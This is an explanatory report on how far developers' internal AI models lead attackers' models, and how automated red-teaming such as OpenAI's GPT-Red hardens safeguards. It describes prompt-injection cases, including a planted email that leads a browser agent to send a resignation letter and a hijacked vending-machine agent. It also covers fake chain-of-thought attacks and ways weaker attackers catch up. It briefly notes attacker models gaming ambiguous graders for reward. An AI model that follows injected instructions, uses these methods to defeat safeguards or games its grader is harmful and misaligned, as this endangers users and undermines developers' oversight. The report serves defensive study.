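# The capability lag between AI developers' internal models and the models attackers can use

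## What the lead is and who it is measured against

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, work with each new model before they release it to the public. A model is internal while the company is using or testing it and nobody outside can access it. It becomes a released closed model when the company offers it to customers, through its own service or a partner's, but keeps its parameters (weights) private. Other developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. Usually, the strongest internal model is more capable than the strongest released closed model, which is more capable than the strongest open-weight model.

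Developers can use a new model to attack the protections on their own products, and fix the weaknesses they find before outsiders have a model as strong. The lead, in this sense, is how far the strongest model used to test a protection is ahead of the strongest model an attacker can use. Its size depends on the attacker, and on whether it is measured in months or in capability.

### Safeguards and the ways around them

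A safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing a model. For example, the maker of a tutoring program may want it to give pupils hints but never homework answers. The maker can train the underlying model to decline when a pupil asks for an answer, which is called refusal training. It can also add a filter that catches answers before they reach the screen, watch the logs for pupils who keep trying, and close their accounts. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with nominees from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish measures inside a model's parameters from measures that surround the model in use. They rate filters as very effective against misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks.

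A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Here, it is a wording that the user, as the attacker, uses to make the tutor hand over the answers. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of someone else who hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that reads pages and clicks for its user. A planted email in the user's inbox contains instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the planted text as an order, and sends the resignation letter.

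Red-teaming is the search for such failures on the defender's behalf. The tutor's maker might ask five colleagues to spend an afternoon coaxing answers out of it, then train it on whatever worked. In automated red-teaming, another AI model does the coaxing on a far larger scale. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which an attack defeats the safeguards within a stated number of attempts. The rate depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed. According to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of only 7 per cent per attempt would produce that figure (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52).

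### The defenders' argument

The case for valuing the lead runs through four premises:

1. The developer has a stronger model before anyone outside does.
2. A stronger model finds more weaknesses in a given set of safeguards.
3. The developer repairs what it finds before release.
4. Attackers arrive later, with weaker models.

If all four hold, most of what attackers could find is gone by the time they start looking.

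OpenAI comes close to this argument in the Atlas post. It wants to discover new attacks internally before attackers use them, and it trains its most capable models as attackers so that improvements in the underlying models carry over to the attacks. But it also counts on advantages besides a newer model: access to the target's internals, knowledge of the defences, a great deal of computing power, and access to the target's written reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose to outside users. Outside attackers would still lack all of these even if the capability lead were zero.

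Few dispute that developers have the stronger model first, but sources disagree about how long they have it to themselves. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on undisclosed models, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside the company before release. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after they finish training and evaluation. There is direct experimental support for the claim that stronger models find more attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that the capability gap, measured as the difference in benchmark scores between the attacking model and its target, predicts how often jailbreaks succeed.

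Repair looks like the least reliable step. Developers rely heavily on adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to withstand them. Bengio and colleagues call the result a "cat and mouse" game because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. OpenAI thinks a full solution to prompt injection is unlikely.

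The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. Suppose a developer's model finds many ways past a filter and the developer closes them all. An amateur who stumbles on one the model missed still gets through. The argument therefore requires that the stronger attacker has already found most of what a weaker one would find. OpenAI reports that its attacking model discovered strategies its human red-teamers had missed, but testing this requirement would mean measuring how many of the humans' discoveries the model also made.

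Sceptics raise two objections to the idea that attackers come late and badly equipped. The first accepts that developers have a lead but holds that it is short, because open-weight models follow within months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them "only several months" behind the proprietary frontier, and notes how easily anyone who has such a model can disable the external safeguards around it. The second objection is that attackers need not wait, because a released model is itself a capable attacker, and anyone with access can try to use it against its own safeguards from the day of release. There is then no capability gap between attacker and target, and the developer keeps a lead only if it has a newer internal model by that time and has used it for testing.

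### Three attackers

An attacker who uses a released closed model has the best model on the market, but runs it on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor and filter the traffic, ban the account, and tighten the safeguards once it discovers an attack. The model also has its own safeguards and may refuse to help. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes these controls and adds that the developer can withdraw a model altogether. Anthropic did this in June 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. It cut off every user of two of its models after the US Department of Commerce put export controls on them, reportedly after learning that users could jailbreak them. The developer's lead over this attacker is the holding time,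 which is the time between a model becoming usable inside the developer and its release.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately gives up some capability but avoids supervision, because there is no account to ban and no log for anyone to read. Having the weights also often makes it easy to undo refusal training, and nobody can recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that none of the training measures, classifiers and usage policies that closed developers rely on gives reliable assurance for open-weight models. AISI's testers met little resistance from the safeguards on the recent open-weight models they tried. The developer's lead over this attacker is longer because it is the holding time plus the open-weight lag, which is the time between a capability level appearing in a released closed model and in an open-weight one.

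A thief who takes the weights of an internal model gets both frontier capability and privacy, and the developer has no lead until it trains something better. If the stolen model is also the model under attack, the thief can inspect its internals and read its undisclosed reasoning, which removes several of the advantages that OpenAI counts on. AI Frontiers points out that a thief who waits for the public release before stealing the weights has already lost months.

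Security protects the lead in this case. AI Frontiers describes a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND, on which level 1 is enough to deter hobbyists and level 5 should withstand the world's most elite attackers. Google claims alignment with level 2 in its documentation for Gemini 2.5. None of the incidents AI Frontiers lists involved stolen weights, but they are still concerning. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, also worries about employees, who would not need to steal an internal model if they had unrestricted access to it.

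### Months and capability

A lead can be measured as the time since the leader reached the follower's current level of capability, or as the difference between their scores on the same date. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, puts the lead over open-weight models in the first five months of 2026 at four months on average, or 8 index points.

The two are related but can move apart. Write C(t) for the leader's capability at date t and L for the follower's lag in months. The follower then stands at C(t − L), and the difference between them on that date is

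C(t) − C(t − L) = L × (the leader's average monthly progress over the last L months).

The capability gap can grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the leader gains one point a month and the follower is six months behind, the gap is 6 points. If progress speeds up to two points a month and the lag stays at six months, the gap grows to 12 points. If the gap instead stays at 6 points at the faster pace, the lag shrinks to three months.

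Whether to measure the lead in capability or in time depends on the use. The chance of finding weaknesses that an attacker will miss depends on capability, if the result in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* holds up. Time matters for repairs and preparations, because people need weeks to retrain, test and ship a model. AISI treats the open-weight lag as "preparation time" for cyber defenders, and AI Frontiers proposes using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer". When progress is fast, defenders can have less time even though their lead in capability is just as large. Leads measured in index points also need some caution, because an index is a constructed scale and 8 points near the top may not give an attacker or defender the same advantage as 8 points lower down.

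### From internal use to open-weight parity

In a hypothetical case, a developer's staff start using a new model on 1 January. For three months only they can run it, and they use it to find and fix weaknesses in the safeguards it will ship with. On 1 April the company releases the model, and customers can try to use it against its own safeguards, under monitoring. By then the staff are using a newer model. On 1 September an open-weight model matches the January model, and anyone with the hardware can run it in private.

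In this example, the holding time is three months and the open-weight lag is five months. If every generation keeps that spacing, the developer's newest internal model is always three months ahead of an attacker who uses released closed models and eight months ahead of one who uses open-weight models. It has no lead over an attacker who has stolen the newest weights.

The safeguards have to work beyond September, however, for the released model's whole service life, meaning as long as it stays available. If that lasts until the following spring, attackers will have open-weight models at least as capable as the January model that guided the repairs for the last half-year. The developer can renew the lead by testing again with newer internal models. Otherwise, the lead shrinks from the day testing stops.

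### Defeating safeguards and hacking software

Most published measurements of the open-weight lag track abilities other than attacking safeguards. Epoch AI's index tracks general capability, and AISI's estimate of four to seven months is for hacking (finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems). Getting a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse may draw on rather different abilities, such as a feel for how a model responds to wording.

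Lags differ by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and AISI warns against generalising from its cyber results to other capabilities. Specialised training also makes a difference that a general index would not register. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to carry out attacks and keeps internal. This model beat a prompted GPT-5.5 at getting a coding agent to leak data.

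The claim that attackers with open-weight models are four months behind at defeating safeguards is therefore an inference. It is reasonable because general benchmark scores predict jailbreak success. But the lag may be longer than the index suggests if a developer trains a model specifically to attack safeguards, or shorter if an outsider does the same with an open-weight model.

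## How developers attack their own safeguards before release

Automated red-teaming runs in a loop. An attacking model tries to break the target, a grader decides which attempts worked, and the developer uses those to repair the target, then attacks again to test the repair. OpenAI described its version in July 2026, in a web page and a technical paper about GPT-Red, its internal attacking model. This account is directly relevant to the defenders' argument because it covers how strong GPT-Red was, where its strength came from, and how many attacks still work after the repairs.

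### One round of the loop

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a stranger could send a meeting invitation that makes a calendar-reading assistant leak its user's files. The developer begins with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker can see and change. The stranger can write the description of one event, but can't edit the user's requests or the assistant's software. OpenAI similarly lets GPT-Red alter only a single tool response (such as what an agent gets back when it runs a search or opens an email) or a few unimportant files. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace. Without these limits, it could succeed by changing things that no real attacker could reach, and the developer would learn nothing useful.

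The attacking model also receives a goal, such as leaking private data or deleting a directory. It drafts an attack, tries it on the target, looks at the response and revises the draft. OpenAI compared revising with making the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that could revise succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

Once the attacking model submits its final attack, automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules of the threat model, for instance by being too long or in a format the tool would never return. A valid attack goes into the target's task, the target continues working, and a grader decides whether the attack succeeded. An ordinary program can do the grading when the rule is simple, such as never revealing a PIN. Jailbreaks are harder to judge, so OpenAI scores the target's answer by how close it comes to a maximally harmful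 one. It excludes jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the target to translate it, because the answer would give an attacker nothing new.

The attacking model earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds. The target earns its reward by ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the user's task. If resistance alone earned the reward, the calendar assistant could get a perfect score by never opening the calendar. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can look safer by doing less. It says that GPT-5.6, which it hardened with GPT-Red, kept its normal capabilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

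OpenAI made the repair by adding GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's ordinary training. It ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for the retest. It also held back one dataset from each type of task, and all of agentic coding, to see whether the resistance would carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Developers can repair the filters around a model too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that unlock many different harmful requests. The search used as much computing as running one Nvidia A100 chip for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. OpenAI used the results to widen the coverage of its safeguards. By OpenAI's count, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those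 on earlier models. Stricter filters also inconvenience legitimate users, so OpenAI lets users retry prompts on a less capable model when the safeguards interfere.

### From the Atlas attacker to GPT-Red

Attacks generated by models used to lack variety, because a model rewarded for success tends to find one attack that works and repeat it. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate many different goals, each with its own grading question. They then trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, and gave it extra reward for attacks that differed from its previous ones.

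In December 2025 OpenAI described an attacker model it had trained, also by reinforcement learning, against the agent in its Atlas browser. Before committing to an attack, the attacker could test drafts several times in a simulator, which ran the browser agent on each draft and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red-teaming had produced simple failures, such as getting a model to output a particular phrase or take a single unwanted action. The Atlas attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps.

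It also found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist them, strengthened the safeguards around it, and shipped the update to all Atlas users. Atlas was already on the market, so its users had been running a vulnerable version until then. The defenders' argument assumes that developers make repairs before release, but OpenAI made some of these afterward.

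GPT-Red goes further by using self-play, in which the attacker and its targets train at the same time. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it does for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. It calls this the largest documented safety training run. Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to several releases, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the web page.

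In smaller self-play experiments, the attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new strategy, fell as the target learned to resist it, and rose again when the attacker switched to another. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the target, so the attacker seems to have kept its old skills while learning new ones. Targets trained against this improving attacker also became more robust than targets trained against a fixed one.

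In preliminary runs with only one target model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When OpenAI trained an early version of the attacker against nine models, it found attacks that exploited each model's particular weaknesses, and these did not always work on the other eight.

By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI uses it to make production models more resistant to attack, but decided not to release it so that its attacking skill stays inside the company. This also prevents outsiders from rerunning OpenAI's tests with the same attacker.

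Other developers train their models against attacks too. OpenAI's paper cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. It also cites a study on defending Google's Gemini as an example of automated red-teaming with a narrower range of goals.

### Where GPT-Red's strength comes from

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public competition from late 2025, in which people tried to hijack AI agents with planted instructions. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, while the human red-teamers found one in 13 per cent.

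Specialised training accounts for only part of that difference, because GPT-Red could also practise on the target. In the paper, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target, and much better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red, which had the same access to the target plus its specialised training, did best. OpenAI cautions that people may think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

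The data-theft test against a coding agent shows the effect of training more clearly, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red had the same tools. OpenAI gave each model ten scenarios and let it choose the order and carry lessons from one to the next. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but then stalled, while GPT-Red solved harder ones. This is decent evidence that the training taught GPT-Red something a prompt can't supply, although it rests on ten scenarios and three runs per model.

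GPT-Red's base model was older than GPT-5.6, the model it hardened, so when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its customers got a newer general-purpose model than the one underneath GPT-Red. This is a problem for the simplest version of the defenders' argument, in which the developer attacks with a newer and stronger model than anyone outside has. As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI still had the better attacker, but its advantage came from specialised training rather than an unreleased generation of models.

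It is unclear how much of GPT-Red's attacking ability comes from its base model. General capability predicts jailbreak success in other experiments, but OpenAI has not reported putting a weaker base model through the same training. If a weaker model trained this way were almost as good an attacker as GPT-Red, an outsider with an open-weight model could in principle build one too.

The paper describes the method openly, so the obstacles to copying it would be practical. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the model's creators, says that training such an attacker from the published idea is not trivial. The team had worked on it for more than a year with OpenAI's computing resources. An outsider would also need a large supply of realistic tasks to attack, which OpenAI obtained by converting tasks it already uses to train its production models. They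 would need target models to practise on as well. Using a released closed model risks a ban, and OpenAI's experiment with nine targets suggests that some attacks developed on an open-weight model would fail on other models.

Outsiders can sometimes find the same weaknesses without building anything like GPT-Red, though. One of GPT-Red's most successful discoveries was the fake chain of thought, planted text that the target acts on because it imitates the target's own reasoning. After MIT Technology Review published its article, an unconnected team said it had come up with a very similar attack around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a hackathon on one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its version before the team first wrote about theirs, and has updated its paper to acknowledge the concurrent work. Even if OpenAI is right about the order, its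 head start on this attack was probably short.

### Advantages other than capability

Besides a newer model, OpenAI relies on advantages such as access to the target's reasoning, which helps when an attack fails. From outside, a refusal looks much the same whether the target rejected the attack at once or almost complied. The Atlas attacker could use the reasoning to identify which part of an attack the target had treated as suspicious. GPT-Red sometimes gets the target's full record of actions, and often the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text. This information helps it judge whether it is getting closer to a successful attack, even when every attempt so far has failed.

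A developer can also fail repeatedly without having its accounts banned, and it can make as many attempts as its computing budget allows. The model it attacks with doesn't need safeguards. In some of the GPT-Red experiments, OpenAI's attacker was an internal "helpful-only" model, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Someone who wants to use a released closed model this way first has to get around its safeguards.

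Developers can learn from real attacks as well as simulated ones. OpenAI looks for attacks across its products, and can add the techniques it finds to its simulated attacks and train against the results. An individual attacker sees only their own attempts and what others publish.

The most important of these advantages is probably the ability to retrain the target. A developer can fix the weaknesses it finds, which an attacker can't do, and must then look for different ones in the next round. Each new version may also break attacks that outsiders have spent time perfecting on the old one.

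Outsiders could replace some of these advantages more easily than others. OpenAI tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but had incomplete information about the model and software behind it. After trying many messages in the simulation, it attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. An outsider who built a similarly accurate simulation could also practise in private, without access to the developer's systems.

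### What still gets through

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 vary enormously depending on which attacks it uses. The company tests ordinary prompt injections, which it calls "indirect", and "direct" ones, which are closer to jailbreaks because the user tries to override the instructions of the developer whose product they are using. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports indirect-attack results of 3.77 per cent for Sol, the flagship model, and 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna, the two smaller models.

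| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% | OpenAI |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% | MIT Technology Review |
| Attacks, datasets and domains held back from training | from 11% to less than 50% | OpenAI |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0%, after correction of one grading error | OpenAI |

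The improvement over older models is large on most of these tests. Fake chain-of-thought attacks worked about 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's strongest attacks worked more than 90 per cent of the time on GPT-5. OpenAI also says that, on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. That claim is harder to use because OpenAI does not name the earlier model, and readers can't work out from a ratio alone how many failures remain.

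The figure of 3.77 per cent is the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of attempts. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 attempts. After 100 attempts the chance would be

1 − (1 − 0.0377)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent,

and a thousand attempts would produce about 38 successes. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* likewise points out that a sizeable number would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts, and considers the result similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

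Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the developer or the attacker. Some scenarios may be easy to break and others nearly impossible, so a hundred attempts at a hard one would achieve less than the formula implies. But an attacker who has found one injection that works can email it to a thousand people, and many more than 38 of those emails may succeed before the developer notices.

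The rates also apply to the model alone. OpenAI ran the indirect tests without the safeguards around the model and expects real attackers to succeed less often. TechRepublic notes that the harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If a person must approve every payment, for example, an attack can succeed without any money being lost.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections has since risen from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent with Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. By the same arithmetic, an attacker would now need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success, and 100 attempts would give them a 19 per cent chance. This is a substantial gain against attackers who have to make each attempt by hand, but it helps much less against those who can automate their attempts without losing their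 account.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in good results. Jessica Ji, who works on AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that the results look very promising, but she was judging the approach and did not repeat the tests. OpenAI brought in an outside firm, Gray Swan, for some of its prompt-injection tests of Astra.

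GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and many of the test attacks, so a model might learn to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks and remain vulnerable to attackers who work differently. The results on held-back material justify some of this concern. GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89 per cent of those attacks, which is impressive given that OpenAI had chosen them to be difficult or unfamiliar, but far below the 99.95 per cent it achieved against GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI improved its jailbreak tests for Astra. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model that had contributed nothing to the training data, and the attackers that could adapt over several turns were also new to Astra. Astra still did better than its predecessors, so at least some of its resistance extends to attackers it had not trained against.

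The repairs also seem to help most against the kinds of attack that the attacking model is good at. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and image-based attacks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did, despite its large gains against prompt injection. OpenAI describes these results as provisional, but they fit the view that repairs for one kind of attack may not protect against another.

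The human attacks from the 2025 competition come closest to testing whether a strong attacker finds what weaker ones would find. GPT-5.6 withstood all of them, which is consistent with the defenders' argument. However, people wrote those attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them, so the test doesn't show how the same people would do with a few days to attack GPT-5.6. OpenAI's practice suggests that they would find something. People still discover attacks that GPT-Red misses, according to MIT Technology Review, and OpenAI has begun giving such attacks to GPT-Red and asking it to find all the variations.

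Graders also add uncertainty. Some of OpenAI's attacking models learned to earn rewards from ambiguous rules, where the target's response was reasonable but the grader counted it as a failure. OpenAI revised the grading for its direct-injection tests of GPT-5.6 to make this harder. Small grading errors matter more as models improve. A failure rate of 0.05 per cent is one in 2,000, so a grader that wrongly flagged one safe response in 2,000 could produce the entire figure. It is more dangerous for a grader to miss some type of harmful response, because those failures aren't counted, the attacking model gets no reward for finding more of them, and the developer has no reason to fix them.

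For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI reports a stricter measure than the average success rate. The model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in every one of a set number of attempts. This better reflects the risk from a persistent attacker, who needs only one success. It also makes the result more sensitive to grading errors, because one wrongly flagged response among hundreds can turn a pass into a failure.

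## How much an attacker's relative capability matters

GPT-Red owed much of its success to training and practice, so its results don't show how much a developer gains just from attacking with a stronger model than outsiders have. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025), later revised as *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this more directly. Relative capability matters a good deal in its results. But a lead of a few months probably affects how likely an attack is to succeed without determining whether it does, and attackers can make up part of the difference in other ways.

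### Six hundred pairs of models

The researchers had language models try to jailbreak other language models, in more than 600 pairings with 29 different targets. The attackers used four families of attack that imitate how human red-teamers persuade a model to comply. They had up to 25 attempts at each harmful request, taken from a standard collection called HarmBench. The researchers measured the capability of attackers and targets by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

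More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers with high scores on the social-science parts of the exam also tended to succeed more often, which makes some sense if jailbreaking a model is like persuading a person. A developer whose new model is mainly better at mathematics may therefore gain less from using it as an attacker than its overall score suggests. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks far better than their capability predicted.

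To turn the trend into a formula, the researchers convert each score p into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 0.88 to 0.90 counts for more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.52. The capability gap is

d = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

and for each target they fit a straight line:

logit(attack success rate) = k × d + b.

k measures how strongly the success rate depends on the capability gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. For the median target, the paper gives k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

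The minus sign is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It implies that an attacker as capable as its target succeeds only 31 per cent of the time, yet the paper calls such an attacker "highly effective". When fitted to individual targets, b is positive for 19 of the 23 targets that the researchers don't treat as outliers, with a median of about 1.2. A value of +0.79 would fit better, although it is still below that median. The table shows the results of both values for a target that scores 0.85.

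| Attacker | Score | Gap d | Success if b = −0.79 | Success if b = +0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | 0.88 | 0.26 | 41% | 77% |
| Model equal to the target | 0.85 | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| Open-weight model | 0.80 | −0.35 | 20% | 55% |

These scores are illustrative. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62, so the example applies the formula well outside the range of the data. The formula is also sensitive to small errors in scores near the top of the scale. If the internal model's true score were 0.90, its gap over the target would be 0.46, almost twice the gap in the example.

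### What a small lead changes

The sign of b affects every success rate in the table, but the comparison between attackers depends only on k. Moving from the open-weight attacker to the internal one multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9 in either column. The lead is valuable mainly because it lets the developer test with harsher attacks than it expects to face, and so see more failures before release than a weaker attacker would produce afterwards.

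The formula also implies that the lead loses value gradually, so the developer's testing does not suddenly become worthless on a particular date. With b = +0.79, the open-weight attacker's success rate rises from 55 to 60 per cent when its score goes from 0.80 to 0.82, and to 69 per cent when it matches the target's 0.85. The sharp drop that the researchers describe appears across much wider gaps. For instance, an attacker that scores 0.30 against a target that scores 0.60 would succeed only 20 per cent of the time.

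Google DeepMind has since run a similar comparison with much stronger models, using prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools for its user and the attacker can alter the last tool result the agent receives. The attacker wins if the agent then makes one specific tool call unrelated to the user's task. Most previous tests used openly malicious goals, which a model might refuse out of general caution even if it fell for the injection. Kurakin and colleagues therefore chose goals that are not necessarily harmful.

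Sixteen copies of the attacking model worked on each scenario in eight teams, sharing notes and a leaderboard of their best attempts. The table shows the share of scenarios they broke within 150 attempts.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
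| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Capability clearly matters here too, but attacking ability improves much less evenly than a smooth formula suggests. The three Flash models were about equally good attackers, so being one or two versions ahead helped very little. Argon, the strongest model in the study, was far better than all of them. A developer with a newer internal model therefore can't assume that the model is a better attacker, and may need to measure this for each new model.

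The effect also depends on the target. Every attacker broke Kimi K3 in more than 90 per cent of scenarios, so a stronger attacker could add little. Among the Gemini models, only Argon itself had any real success against Argon. Open-weight attackers did slightly better than the Gemini Flash models, with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each breaking Argon in about 3 per cent of scenarios and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none. Comparing Argon with these open-weight attackers is probably the closest published match to comparing a developer's internal model with the models attackers can use. Argon succeeded roughly four times as often as the best of them. But the result comes from only 100 scenarios, and Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models.

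They also suggest that skill at prompt injection correlates with skill at hacking, because Argon was far ahead on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The correlation looks weak among the other models. GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 only 32, yet they were about equally good at attacking Argon.

### Why some targets resist better than others

Attack success depends on more than the capability gap between attacker and target. When DeepMind had models attack copies of themselves, so that the gap was zero, Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 83 per cent of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 18 per cent, 3.8 Flash in 27 per cent and Argon in 13 per cent. The differences most likely come from how Google trained each model to resist. Training may also explain why Panfilov's early Llama models resisted attacks so well, and why capable open-weight models did so badly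 against DeepMind's attackers.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) ran an automated multi-turn attack against ten large models, testing 100 harmful behaviours on each. Across the nine models it compared, it found no relationship between the target's size and the attack's success (a correlation of −0.12). Size is only a rough proxy for capability, so this doesn't contradict Panfilov and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that the next model will be safer because it is bigger.

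*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models. Its strongest attack, which tries many variations and adapts to the target's replies, succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8, 5.0 per cent against Fable 5 and 8.8 per cent against Fable 5.1, so the newest model was no harder to break than the oldest. A much simpler attack, which makes one attempt at persuasion without feedback, succeeded in 3.0, 0.4 and 7.6 per cent of attempts respectively. Against Fable 5.1, the stronger attack was hardly better than the simple one. When a simple attack can exploit a model's weaknesses, attackers need little skill, and the developer's lead in capability doesn't protect the model until someone fixes those weaknesses.

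### How weaker attackers catch up

Specialised training can also make a model a better attacker. GPT-Red beat an ordinary GPT-5.5 when both had the same tools, and much smaller models can benefit too. Kurakin and colleagues recount that earlier researchers used reinforcement learning to train small models to get past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which were then among the best available. This training needs only a signal of whether each attempt worked, not access to the target's weights, and the resulting attacks transfer reasonably well to other targets. A small attacker's benchmark score can therefore badly understate the danger, although such attackers' attacks tend to lack variety.

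*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) proposes going further and updating the attacker model's weights during the attack. It argues that if the weights stay fixed, the attacker's success depends almost entirely on how many attempts it can make. Updating them requires the ability to retrain the model, which is easy with an open-weight model and usually impossible with a closed one.

Weaker attackers can also use what stronger ones have learned. DeepMind gave its attackers a database of strategies that had worked in its earlier attacks on an older Gemini. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the database raised the success rate of a 3.8 Flash attacker from 9 to 27 per cent. Argon's rate rose only from 65 to 66 per cent, presumably because it could work out similar strategies by itself. So when attackers publish or trade methods that work, those with weaker models gain the most, and the developer loses some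 of its advantage even if no new model is released.

Strong attackers can still learn from past successes. When DeepMind started with an empty database and added each success as the test went on, 3.8 Flash reached 39 per cent and Argon 95, each 30 percentage points higher than when the database stayed empty. A developer can keep such a record across every model it tests, and that record may help as much as a new generation of attacker.

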